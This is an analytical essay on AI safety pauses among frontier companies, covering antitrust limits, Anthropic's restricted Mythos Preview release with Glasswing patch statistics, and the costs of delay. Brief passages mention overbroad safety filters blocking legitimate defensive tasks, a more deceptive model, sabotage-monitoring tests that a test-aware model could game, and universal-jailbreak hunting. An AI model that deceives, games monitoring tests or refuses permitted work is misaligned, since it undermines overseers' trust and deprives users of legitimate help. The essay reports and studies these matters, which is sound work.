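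Some practices have spread in roughly this way. OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind followed by May 2024. The use of embedded evaluators spread faster. OpenAI announced its pilot 65 days after Anthropic promised to allow them.

Neither case shows that companies adopted the practice to attract recruits or customers. METR had proposed frameworks before any company had one, and governments obtained most of the later pledges at the Seoul summit. OpenAI brought in outside evaluators while it was under heavy criticism for the attack on Hugging Face. It gave them narrower access than employees have, so a practice may become weaker as rivals copy it.

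In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the recruiting effect but warns that it could mislead other companies. Applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever practice it is known for, and other companies may then overestimate how much recruits care about that practice. His more serious objection is to the strategy as a whole. Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over others but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz believes Anthropic's standards are still too low, in which case the harm from this acceleration may outweigh the good its example does.

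Looser safety rules can also spread from one company to another. Four leading companies have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, some by making them depend on what competitors do. When Anthropic dropped its pledge, one of its executives argued that promising to act alone made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

Delay is the safety practice that rivals are least likely to copy. A company that copies a published filter saves itself research and can sell a safer product, but copying a six-week delay brings no such saving and sets the company back six weeks. Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's August pause, and paused some training only after incidents of its own. By early December no competitor was publicly known to have matched Anthropic's delay to pretraining, though five days is too short to judge whether any would.

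The evidence therefore supports Amodei's argument about practices that demand little of a company or help it sell its products, but the evidence for his argument about delay is mostly his own testimony.

### What the companies promised in September

On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked with his staff about a voluntary safety pause coordinated with rival companies. The next day, the heads of the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace, all within nine hours.

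According to Berkowitz's timeline, Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m., and an hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI was formerly xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Musk had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause but had stayed out of more recent industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the essay's direction was correct, though "the details need working through". Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman also expected the shift to safety to have downsides, but thought them worth accepting to maintain confidence in American companies.

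The four messages endorsed an idea without setting a date, a limit or a penalty. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic that night to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that this was either an election-season stunt or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies already in the lead.

Amodei's essay was more specific. It proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order, and progress on them has been uneven:

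| Step | What had happened by early December |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at every frontier company | Anthropic had begun working with them, and OpenAI had started a pilot |
| Common safety standards, and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, among companies in democracies | A voluntary accord on safety controls, but no agreed limit on pace |
| Coordination between democracies and authoritarian governments | The White House had taken steps towards an incident hotline with China |

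President Trump and six AI companies signed the accord at the White House on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. It creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala). Amodei counts the accord as support for his first step because it advocates similar measures across the industry. Its terms, which *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," fall far short of a promise to slow down.

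Individual companies have done more than the group. OpenAI halted some training in September and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run and introduced its 14-day wait, 79 days after Sacks's challenge. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have had no publicly known safety delays since they endorsed the essay.

### OpenAI's November principles

On 30 November, hours after Amodei announced the delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and that a company should have to show its safeguards are good enough before it passes each threshold.

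OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

For two words with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16, its square root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. This is the same uncertainty as in a choice among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

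An outside body could test how well companies' models predict the same unpublished text (measured as perplexity), which makes a perplexity limit easier to agree on than a broad judgement of danger. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 all involved dangers that a perplexity limit could miss.

OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future* leaves open the main terms of the common rules it wants. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but Constantin found no figure for that threshold, no body to check compliance and no penalty for a company that breaks the rules. OpenAI argues that without common rules, careful companies would fall behind, and it cites the "real competitive cost" of its September pause. It also says competition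 drives progress and prevents a concentration of power. Any agreement would have to limit competition without losing those benefits.

Companies also disagree about what to limit, and each would naturally prefer to limit whatever it needs least. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that getting all the frontier developers to agree will be difficult. Amodei favours waiting periods and giving government the power to block dangerous models. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

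### A plan for pausing together

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, had set out a more complete procedure three years earlier:

1. Developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails the tests, its developer pauses certain work.
3. Other developers are told, and pause related work.
4. They analyse the danger and resume only when they have adequate safeguards.

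A company that finds a danger would then wait with its rival and get 50 in the payoff table, instead of waiting alone and getting 0. It would have less reason to hide bad test results. But a company that is behind might welcome any alarm that made the leader wait.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. In the loosest, companies pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the others, they sign an agreement to pause, hire a common auditor whose findings stop all of them, or are required by law to pause. OpenAI's discovery in August that Astra might have critical hacking ability would have been a natural trigger. Under a binding version, its competitors would have had to pause related work, but each company decided for itself.

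### The obstacle in competition law

An agreement between rivals to delay their products can look like a cartel. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that break it risk fines and lawsuits for three times the damage, and executives can go to prison.

An agreement between AI companies to pause may break antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that agreed to pause because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

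An agreement between rivals can be illegal even if it never mentions prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Officials distrust such agreements because companies can use them, as these carmakers did, to hold back improvements the public would want.

The legal risk depends on what the companies do together:

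| Action | Likely legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|
| One company decides alone to wait | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Companies share safety methods and incident reports | Usually low, if they leave out prices and launch plans |
| Companies adopt a common safety standard | Moderate, and higher if it shuts out competitors |
| Companies agree on launch dates or limits on training | High |
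| Companies obey a limit set by law | Low |

The most useful forms of coordination are among the riskiest legally. Amodei calls some of them "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. Informal assurances from officials would not be enough to protect the companies, because customers, competitors and state governments could still sue.

Hammond proposes an arrangement modelled on section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government sponsor voluntary agreements between competing companies for national defence and gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims for actions they take under those agreements. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Hammond's version would let AI companies share safety practices, pay for independent testing, report incidents and enforce a protocol for coordinated delays.

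He wants the exemption to be narrow. A broad one could help established companies agree on prices or keep out newcomers, which is the danger Sacks had in mind. A law that sets the same limit for every company would make an agreement unnecessary, but Congress would have to pass it.

### Should a company wait alone?

The best argument against waiting alone is that it may put a less careful company in front. Suppose a careful company has a 70% chance of being first to a critical capability, with a 2% risk of disaster if it is. Its rival would bring a 6% risk. The total risk is

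0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 6% = 3.2%.

If waiting cuts the careful company's chance of being first to 50%, the total risk rises to 4%. To offset that, the company would have to use the time to reduce its own risk from 2% to 0.4%. The company would also lose influence over customers, recruits and lawmakers while they were deciding what to expect of AI companies.

This argument is convincing for a long delay but much less so for a short one. If waiting lowers the company's chance of being first only from 70% to 67%, cutting its own risk from 2% to about 1.8% is enough to make up for it. A company that falls behind can also catch up. Anthropic lost the consumer market after holding back its first chatbot in 2022, but in November 2026 Lotz described it as at the forefront of AI development. And the argument depends on the rival being less careful, which every company has an interest in believing.

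People who favour waiting alone can argue that somebody has to go first. A company that gives something up for caution is more believable when it asks for regulation, and Anthropic's delay is the kind of action Sacks demanded as proof. They can also argue that the delay removes the excuse that no company can slow down alone without regulators, which the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested in early 2026, according to Semafor. Anthropic announced a delay later that year, and its share price rose. Other boards can now see that a short delay need not frighten investors. Lifland thinks the 14-day wait itself gains only days, but values it partly as practice for longer ones.

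If one company waits while competitors carry on and lawmakers do nothing, it can delay more powerful systems only by as much as its own lead. A delay is also a weak signal to rivals if the company gives up little by waiting, so they may learn more from Anthropic's decision to move researchers to safety work than from its postponed training run.

Lifland argues that only a much larger slowdown is enough. He believes researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, so making the risk very small will take many extra years. Even if every American company waited until its lead over China was gone, they would gain a year at most. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume, but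 as slowly as they could without losing the lead.

Irving agrees that laws and treaties would be better than companies acting alone, but warns that they might take years. China would also have to want a deal, and in September Berkowitz saw no comparable change of mind there. Each government would need a way to check that the other was keeping to the deal. Lifland's argument is strongest if safety research needs many years. If another year or two would greatly reduce the risk, as Amodei believes, American companies could gain much of the benefit by waiting together. A single company's delay would then make a small but useful contribution.

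## How to judge what was done with the time, from the case of Claude Mythos Preview

A delay reduces harm only if somebody uses it to remove a danger before the capability spreads anyway. To judge whether that happened, an outsider needs to know what people were supposed to fix, who could fix it, how fast they worked, and what would show that they had finished.

Amodei applies a similar test to the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023. He thinks it "made little sense" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone in a significant way, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from current models.

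This is a good argument about alignment research, but a pause can have other uses. In his own essay, Amodei values extra time for public debate, which could have taken place in 2023 too. Lawmakers could have started earlier on rules like California's, which took effect only in 2026. Programmers could have repaired old software without help from a powerful model. Still, few people would have paid for repairs against an attacker that did not yet exist, so much of the time in a 2023 pause with no agreed task would probably have been wasted.

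### The restriction and its two tasks

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at hacking, and gave it only to chosen defenders. In one test of turning known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, it succeeded 181 times. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

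The defenders belonged to Project Glasswing, a group of about 50 organisations that included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered them $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) called giving trusted teams extra time "a reasonable trade-off". He also checked one of the company's examples and confirmed that OpenBSD's developers had just repaired 27-year-old code.

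The restriction was meant to allow time for two tasks. Software developers had to repair the flaws that the model found, and Anthropic had to build safeguards that would stop the public from using such a model to attack people. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model had found thousands of serious flaws by the launch, and 99% of them were still unfixed. But Anthropic tied a wider release to the safeguards, so it could end the restriction as soon as they were ready, however many flaws remained.

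### What the first 45 days produced

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

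Open-source software went more slowly. Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of them. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094, or 62.4%, were serious. If the same share held for the rest, the model had found

6,202 × 0.624 = about 3,870 serious flaws.

Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain the affected projects, who are often volunteers. These maintainers had patched 75 of the flaws, or 14%. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws.

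Finding a flaw had become the easy part. Somebody then had to reproduce it, judge its severity, check that no fix already existed, and write a report. A maintainer had to design and release a patch, and users had to install it. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average probably covers only flaws that already had a patch, so it leaves out the slow ones. This may be why two weeks seems fast next to the 14% figure. Many of the reports may also have been recent.

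Companies repaired their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security product patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale. They had their own programmers and did not have to wait for a volunteer. The speed of repair seems to have depended more on who owned the code than on which model found the flaw.

### Whether repair caught up

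Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of patches in May. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time was still left. Some maintainers release patches without announcing them, so Anthropic was probably missing a few. Maintainers also had too much work. Later counts help to separate these explanations. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and the company's own update, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026). Both sets of figures cover open-source flaws of every severity, so they can't be compared with the 14%.

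| | 22 May | 2 November | Average change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 | 3 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6% | 12% | |

By November, the 90 days had passed for everything that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, they would cover only

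629 / 1,596 = 39%.

The early date of the first count therefore cannot explain most of the gap. Some reports may never lead to a patch, because the report was mistaken or a maintainer decided the flaw did not matter. But reports were still arriving about seven times as fast as known patches. At three patches a day, maintainers would need about four years to deal with the 4,458 reports without a known patch, even if no more arrived.

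Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how many flaws it can report. By November, outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a way around this limit. Projects that join the service get reports straight from the model, with no human check.

This moves the checking to the maintainers. By early November, the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published the status of 34 such reports. They had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, rated six as low in severity, and not yet decided on nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only for projects that can already keep up with confirmed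 serious reports, and many can't.

Anthropic also plans to put more pressure on maintainers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported that from January 2027, Anthropic will give them 30 days to fix a high- or critical-severity flaw before publishing it. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers are about to find the same flaws, but if a maintainer can't meet it, attackers will be able to read about a flaw that hasn't been fixed.

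### When the ability spread

Developers had much less time than these seven months suggest, because other models caught up. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at cyberattacks as Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, though the network had no active defences. On 13 May, Schneier (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that anyone could already use GPT-5.5.

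Anthropic made its own general release on 9 June, offering Claude Fable 5 to every customer. It gave the Glasswing partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. In the public version, separate AI systems look for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When they find one, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

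Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that reliably defeats the safeguards, and found none. The UK institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic admitted that the filters were too broad and would sometimes catch harmless questions.

A week earlier, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had described safeguards of this strength as something that Anthropic and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop". The company may have finished months of work that week, or accepted broader filters to launch sooner. It also had a commercial reason to hurry, since it had confidentially filed to sell shares just over a week before the release (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). Outsiders cannot tell what changed in that week, though none of this shows that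 the safeguards were weak.

Safeguards are no help once a model of the same ability has open weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AI Security Institute, 2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5. It refused none of the hacking tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42 (Martin, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, 2026). Moonshot published the model's weights in November.

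| Date | Days after the restriction began | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May, at the latest | 36 | A rival model of similar ability is on general release, with safeguards |
| 22 May | 45 | Maintainers have patched 97 of 1,596 reported open-source flaws |
| 9 June | 63 | Anthropic releases Fable 5, with safeguards |
| 2 November | 209 | Maintainers have patched 629 of 5,087 |
| November | 208 to 237 | A model of similar ability has open weights |

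The effective delay depends on how well safeguards work. Suppose Anthropic would otherwise have released Mythos Preview to everyone on 7 April. If criminals can easily get round the safeguards on public models, they had this ability by 13 May, and the restriction delayed them by 36 days at most. If the safeguards held, most criminals had to wait until November, about seven months. In that case, the restriction gave Anthropic time to build its safeguards, which then accounted for most of the remaining delay.

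Leading models have also improved since April. In the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off broke into a better-defended simulated network in every completed run, although the testers had not planted any weaknesses. Software may therefore still have flaws that a newer model can exploit, even after its developer has fixed everything Mythos Preview could find.

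### Have attackers used these flaws?

Few known attacks have involved flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck, a security company that tracks which flaws attackers use, had linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic by November. Attackers had exploited two of them, one in the publishing system Ghost and one in the file-sharing program Rejetto HTTP File Server.

VulnCheck's researcher Patrick Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. He may be right about many of the flaws, since attackers need only a few good ones and ignore the rest. But the number would also be low if maintainers had fixed the flaws in time. It also leaves out flaws that are not yet public, which may include the worst unrepaired ones. The count would be more useful alongside the exploitation rate, over the same number of months, for similar flaws that people found without AI.

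### How much of the window was used

Large software companies made good use of the time. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws quickly, Palo Alto Networks put out a release with over five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Even a short head start could help companies like these, which have security staff and can send updates to their users.

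The partners' later totals are less informative. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the number of flaws the partners confirmed between April and July at 129,000 or more, based on a survey of only some of them. This figure doesn't show how many of the flaws they fixed.

Anthropic also finished its own task of building safeguards, judging by the tests it published. Most of the work on open-source software was still undone when Kimi's weights came out. Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and Anthropic was still checking most of what its models had found. An attacker can still use a flaw on any computer without the patch, and nobody has published how many users installed the patches.

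A longer restriction would have made little difference to this. At the average rate since May, another 30 days would have added roughly 97 known open-source patches. More maintainers, or better-paid ones, would have helped more. Anthropic originally budgeted 25 times as much for free use of the model as for donations to open-source security. Partners can use the model to write patches as well as to find flaws, but that balance looks wrong when progress was limited by human work. By June Anthropic had recognised this and promised to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them.

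### Objections to the restriction

Defenders outside the programme had to wait, though they faced the same attackers. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need advanced tools of this kind. It began with about 50 partners and announced about 150 more on 2 June, eight weeks later. The group did not include many organisations from health care, power and water until then.

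This objection is weaker because repairs were slow. If maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, giving the model to thousands more people would have added reports but few patches. The partners' repairs also protect everyone who installs their updates. But neither point justifies excluding a hospital group or a small software company that had programmers ready to fix its own code, since access to the model could have led directly to repairs.

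Access is now wider but still depends on Anthropic's approval. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set out three levels of access for security professionals whom the company has vetted. The Hacker News reported that, in a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cybersecurity tasks, the filters blocked 46 at the level for purely defensive work and none at the level for teams that carry out authorised attacks. Customers outside the programme could not get past the first prompt on any task.

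Critics can also object that a private company decided who would be safer. The first partners included some of the world's largest technology companies, which learned about weaknesses in their products before smaller competitors could look for their own. Anthropic says it chose organisations whose software many others depend on. For most of the partners it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible criterion, and someone has to choose the partners in any restricted release. A public body could do so with more legitimacy, though perhaps more slowly.

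The third objection is that most of the figures come from Anthropic, whose decision they are supposed to justify. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy" in the data and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Anthropic had already said that publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers, which is true.

Anthropic has since made some of its claims easier to check. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a code calculated from the flaw's details. When it later publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company has not changed them. This shows that Anthropic had written up the flaw by the date it published the hash, but not that the flaw was serious or that anyone repaired it.

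The numbers still need to be read carefully. VulnCheck found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public list, against the 629 that the company reports, perhaps partly because the company reveals details only after the deadline for each flaw. The list also has more than 1,600 duplicates. Garrity attributes them to the long wait, during which somebody else may find and fix the same flaw. But according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a duplicate is a flaw that the company's own models found twice, so the duplicates are not evidence that others found the flaws first. Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed flaws are real is also weaker than it looks, because the same page says that the figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix.

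### When the time goes to alignment research

Time spent repairing software is unusually easy to judge. Nobody knows how many flaws remain, but each patch removes a specific flaw, and outsiders can check that the old attack no longer works. If Anthropic spends its six-week delay on alignment research, they will have no similar list of fixes to check. Researchers may stop a model from deceiving people in every test they can think of, but it may still deceive them in a situation they did not test. A method that works on this model may also fail on the next one.

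Papers published, staff moved and hours worked measure effort, so they are poor substitutes for a count of patches. A better approach would be for the company to choose its measures before the delay begins. For example, outsiders could build hidden tests that give a model a chance to sabotage its task, record how often the company's monitors catch it, and repeat the exercise with new tests at the end of the delay. A rise in the share of sabotage caught from 60% in November to 90% in January would suggest that the monitoring had improved, although a model that recognises the tests could make the result look better than it is.

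Amodei may extend the delay in January, but he has not said publicly what progress would satisfy him. Progress on security is easier to count, because it includes repairs like those in Glasswing. EconoTimes reported on 30 November that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Judging that number requires knowing how many issues remain and whether any would let a thief reach the model's weights.

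## What is lost while a system is held back

While a model is held back, people go without any benefits it would have brought. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a new treatment had arrived sooner. The blog post *Peltzman Revisited* (2023) uses the term "invisible graveyard" for people who die waiting for a good drug, and argues that decisions favour delay because nobody sees these deaths.

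### The case against waiting

Even people who want to slow AI down accept that waiting could lead to more deaths. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the argument much further. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean about 1,400 more years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy when

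(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 97%.

The calculation counts only people alive today. Because it compares only the average years of life remaining, a plan certain to kill 97% of people would also pass if the other 3% lived another 1,400 years. In Bostrom's fuller models, safety work reduces the risk over time, and the best wait in most cases is between zero and several years. He adds that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still finds the paper's leaning towards speed "abhorrent". He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, so not everyone alive today sees an early launch as in their interest.

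Other losses are smaller but easier to measure. The companies that repaired their own software with Claude Opus 4.7, for example, fixed about 700 flaws a week. If they had waited an extra week for the model and had no other tool, each of those repairs would have come a week later.

Users may also be left with a less safe model. While OpenAI held Astra back, its customers had GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI tried to trick both models into helping with hacking, Sol refused 59% of the requests and Astra refused 91.5%. But OpenAI strengthened Astra's protections during the delay, so Astra would probably have refused fewer requests if it had been released in early August. Astra is also better at hacking, so each request it fails to refuse can do more harm. GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessors, so cancelling it left customers with the safer model.

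Some of the loss continues after a system is released. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with legitimate work more than it ultimately wants, including work to defend computer systems. If the monitoring pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that another company's software runs through OpenAI's API stops.

Some executives object to any coordinated slowdown. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg thinks companies already have the incentive to train safely at their own pace, partly because they face "significant liability". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, argues that market forces are enough without new laws.

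### A week for one model and a week for all of AI

Delaying one model by a week does far less harm than delaying the whole field by a week, because customers can use other companies' models and researchers elsewhere can keep working. A week's delay to the whole field makes every later treatment and tool arrive a week late.

Anthropic's six-week postponement shows how large the difference can be. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, and it may delay the most useful ones by about as much. If superintelligence ended all deaths on the day it arrived, the cost of each delay would be

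42 × 170,000 = 7.1 million lives for six weeks, or

2 × 170,000 = 340,000 to 3 × 170,000 = 510,000 lives for two or three days.

Even the smaller figures are far too high for any AI that companies are likely to build soon. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. But the loss from a delay could still be serious. If an AI-designed treatment would save 1,000 lives a day and it arrives two days late, 2,000 people die who could have lived.

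Slowing the growth of computing power can delay the whole field. Under the assumptions of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, if computing power grew half as fast for a year, the length of tasks AI can complete would increase only as much as it otherwise would have in six months. Anything that depended on AI completing longer tasks would then come six months late, unless developers caught up.

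### What people can use instead

The loss from holding back one model depends on the best alternative its users have. Suppose a new model would save 10 million people five hours each per week. If they had no alternative, they would lose 50 million hours for each week the model was held back. If an existing model already saved them four hours each, they would lose 10 million hours, and if a rival's model saved them 4.8 hours each, they would lose 2 million.

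How well other models can replace a restricted one may depend on the task. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, most people could probably write letters or ordinary software almost as well with an older model. Security teams could not replace it so easily, because earlier models were far worse at turning software flaws into working attacks. By mid-May, anyone could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which gave defenders outside Anthropic's programme a close substitute.

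It gave attackers one too. If customers lose nothing because a rival offers the same abilities, the delay also does little to keep those abilities from criminals. A company therefore cannot easily claim that its delay cost the public nothing and also kept a dangerous tool out of the world. Both claims can be true only if rivals match what is useful about the model and lack what is dangerous:

| | Rivals lack the dangerous ability | Rivals have the dangerous ability |
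|---|---|---|
| **Rivals have the useful abilities** | Little lost, much safety gained | Little lost, little safety gained |
| **Rivals lack the useful abilities** | Much lost, much safety gained | Much lost, little safety gained |

OpenAI released Astra for most purposes but gave its full hacking functions only to chosen testers. Separating useful abilities from dangerous ones this way works best when the dangerous ones have few ordinary uses. It works badly for hacking because people who defend software need many of the same skills as people who attack it.

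A delay can even increase the danger if customers switch to a model with weaker safeguards. Mulligan (2022) points out in *Peltzman Revisited* that before American drug regulators approve a treatment, many patients turn to remedies the regulators do not control, some of them useless or unsafe. Similarly, a programmer who cannot get a closely monitored model may download an open-weight one that nobody monitors.

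### Two ways to get a drug wrong

Drug regulators have faced a similar choice for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. A regulator can err by approving a useless or harmful drug (a Type I error) or by keeping a good drug from patients (a Type II error). Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, note that a regulator could avoid approving any bad drugs by rejecting every drug.

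Trials usually allow a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work, and include enough patients to give a drug that does work about an 80% chance of approval. Suppose that companies test 100 drugs and half of them work. The table compares the usual standard with a looser one, using the same number of patients:

| Chance of approving a drug that doesn't work | Bad drugs approved | Good drugs held back |
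|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.25 | 10 |
| 25% | 12.5 | 0.8 |

The looser standard lets through about 11 more bad drugs and about 9 more good ones. It is the better choice if holding back a good drug does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as approving a bad one.

### Peltzman's study of the 1962 drug law

In 1962 the United States, which already required proof that a new drug was safe, began to require proof that it worked. The law also removed the 180-day limit on the regulator's decision. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) asked whether patients had benefited from the changes.

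Peltzman first estimated how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. He used data on prescriptions and spending on doctors from before 1963 to predict the number for later years. His model predicted about 41 new chemical drugs a year, almost the same as before the law, but companies introduced only 16. A comparison with Britain provides a partial check on this estimate. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a 54% fall in the ratio. For those later years, Peltzman's model estimated that the United States introduced 66% fewer new drugs than it would have without the law.

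He then estimated what the missing drugs had been worth to patients. From prices and sales he calculated consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they paid. One year's new drugs had given buyers a surplus of $51.9 million a year before the law and gave them $9.9 million afterwards. Peltzman treated that annual loss as permanent and discounted future losses at 10% a year:

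(51.9 − 9.9) / 0.10 = $420 million.

The law could still have been worthwhile if it had saved patients from wasting money on useless drugs. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated claims had fooled doctors before 1962, they would have stopped prescribing the drugs after some experience with them. But sales of the older drugs held up over four years about as well as sales of the newer ones, which suggested that little money had been wasted. He also used ratings by experts at the American Medical Association to estimate the saving. On pessimistic assumptions, it was $139 million for each year's drugs, or $56 million if doctors gradually stopped prescribing the poor ones.

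After these adjustments, Peltzman estimated that patients lost $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from new drugs. Weaker competition raised prices and cost them about $50 million more. He compared the overall effect to a 5% to 10% tax on the $5 billion a year Americans spent on prescription drugs.

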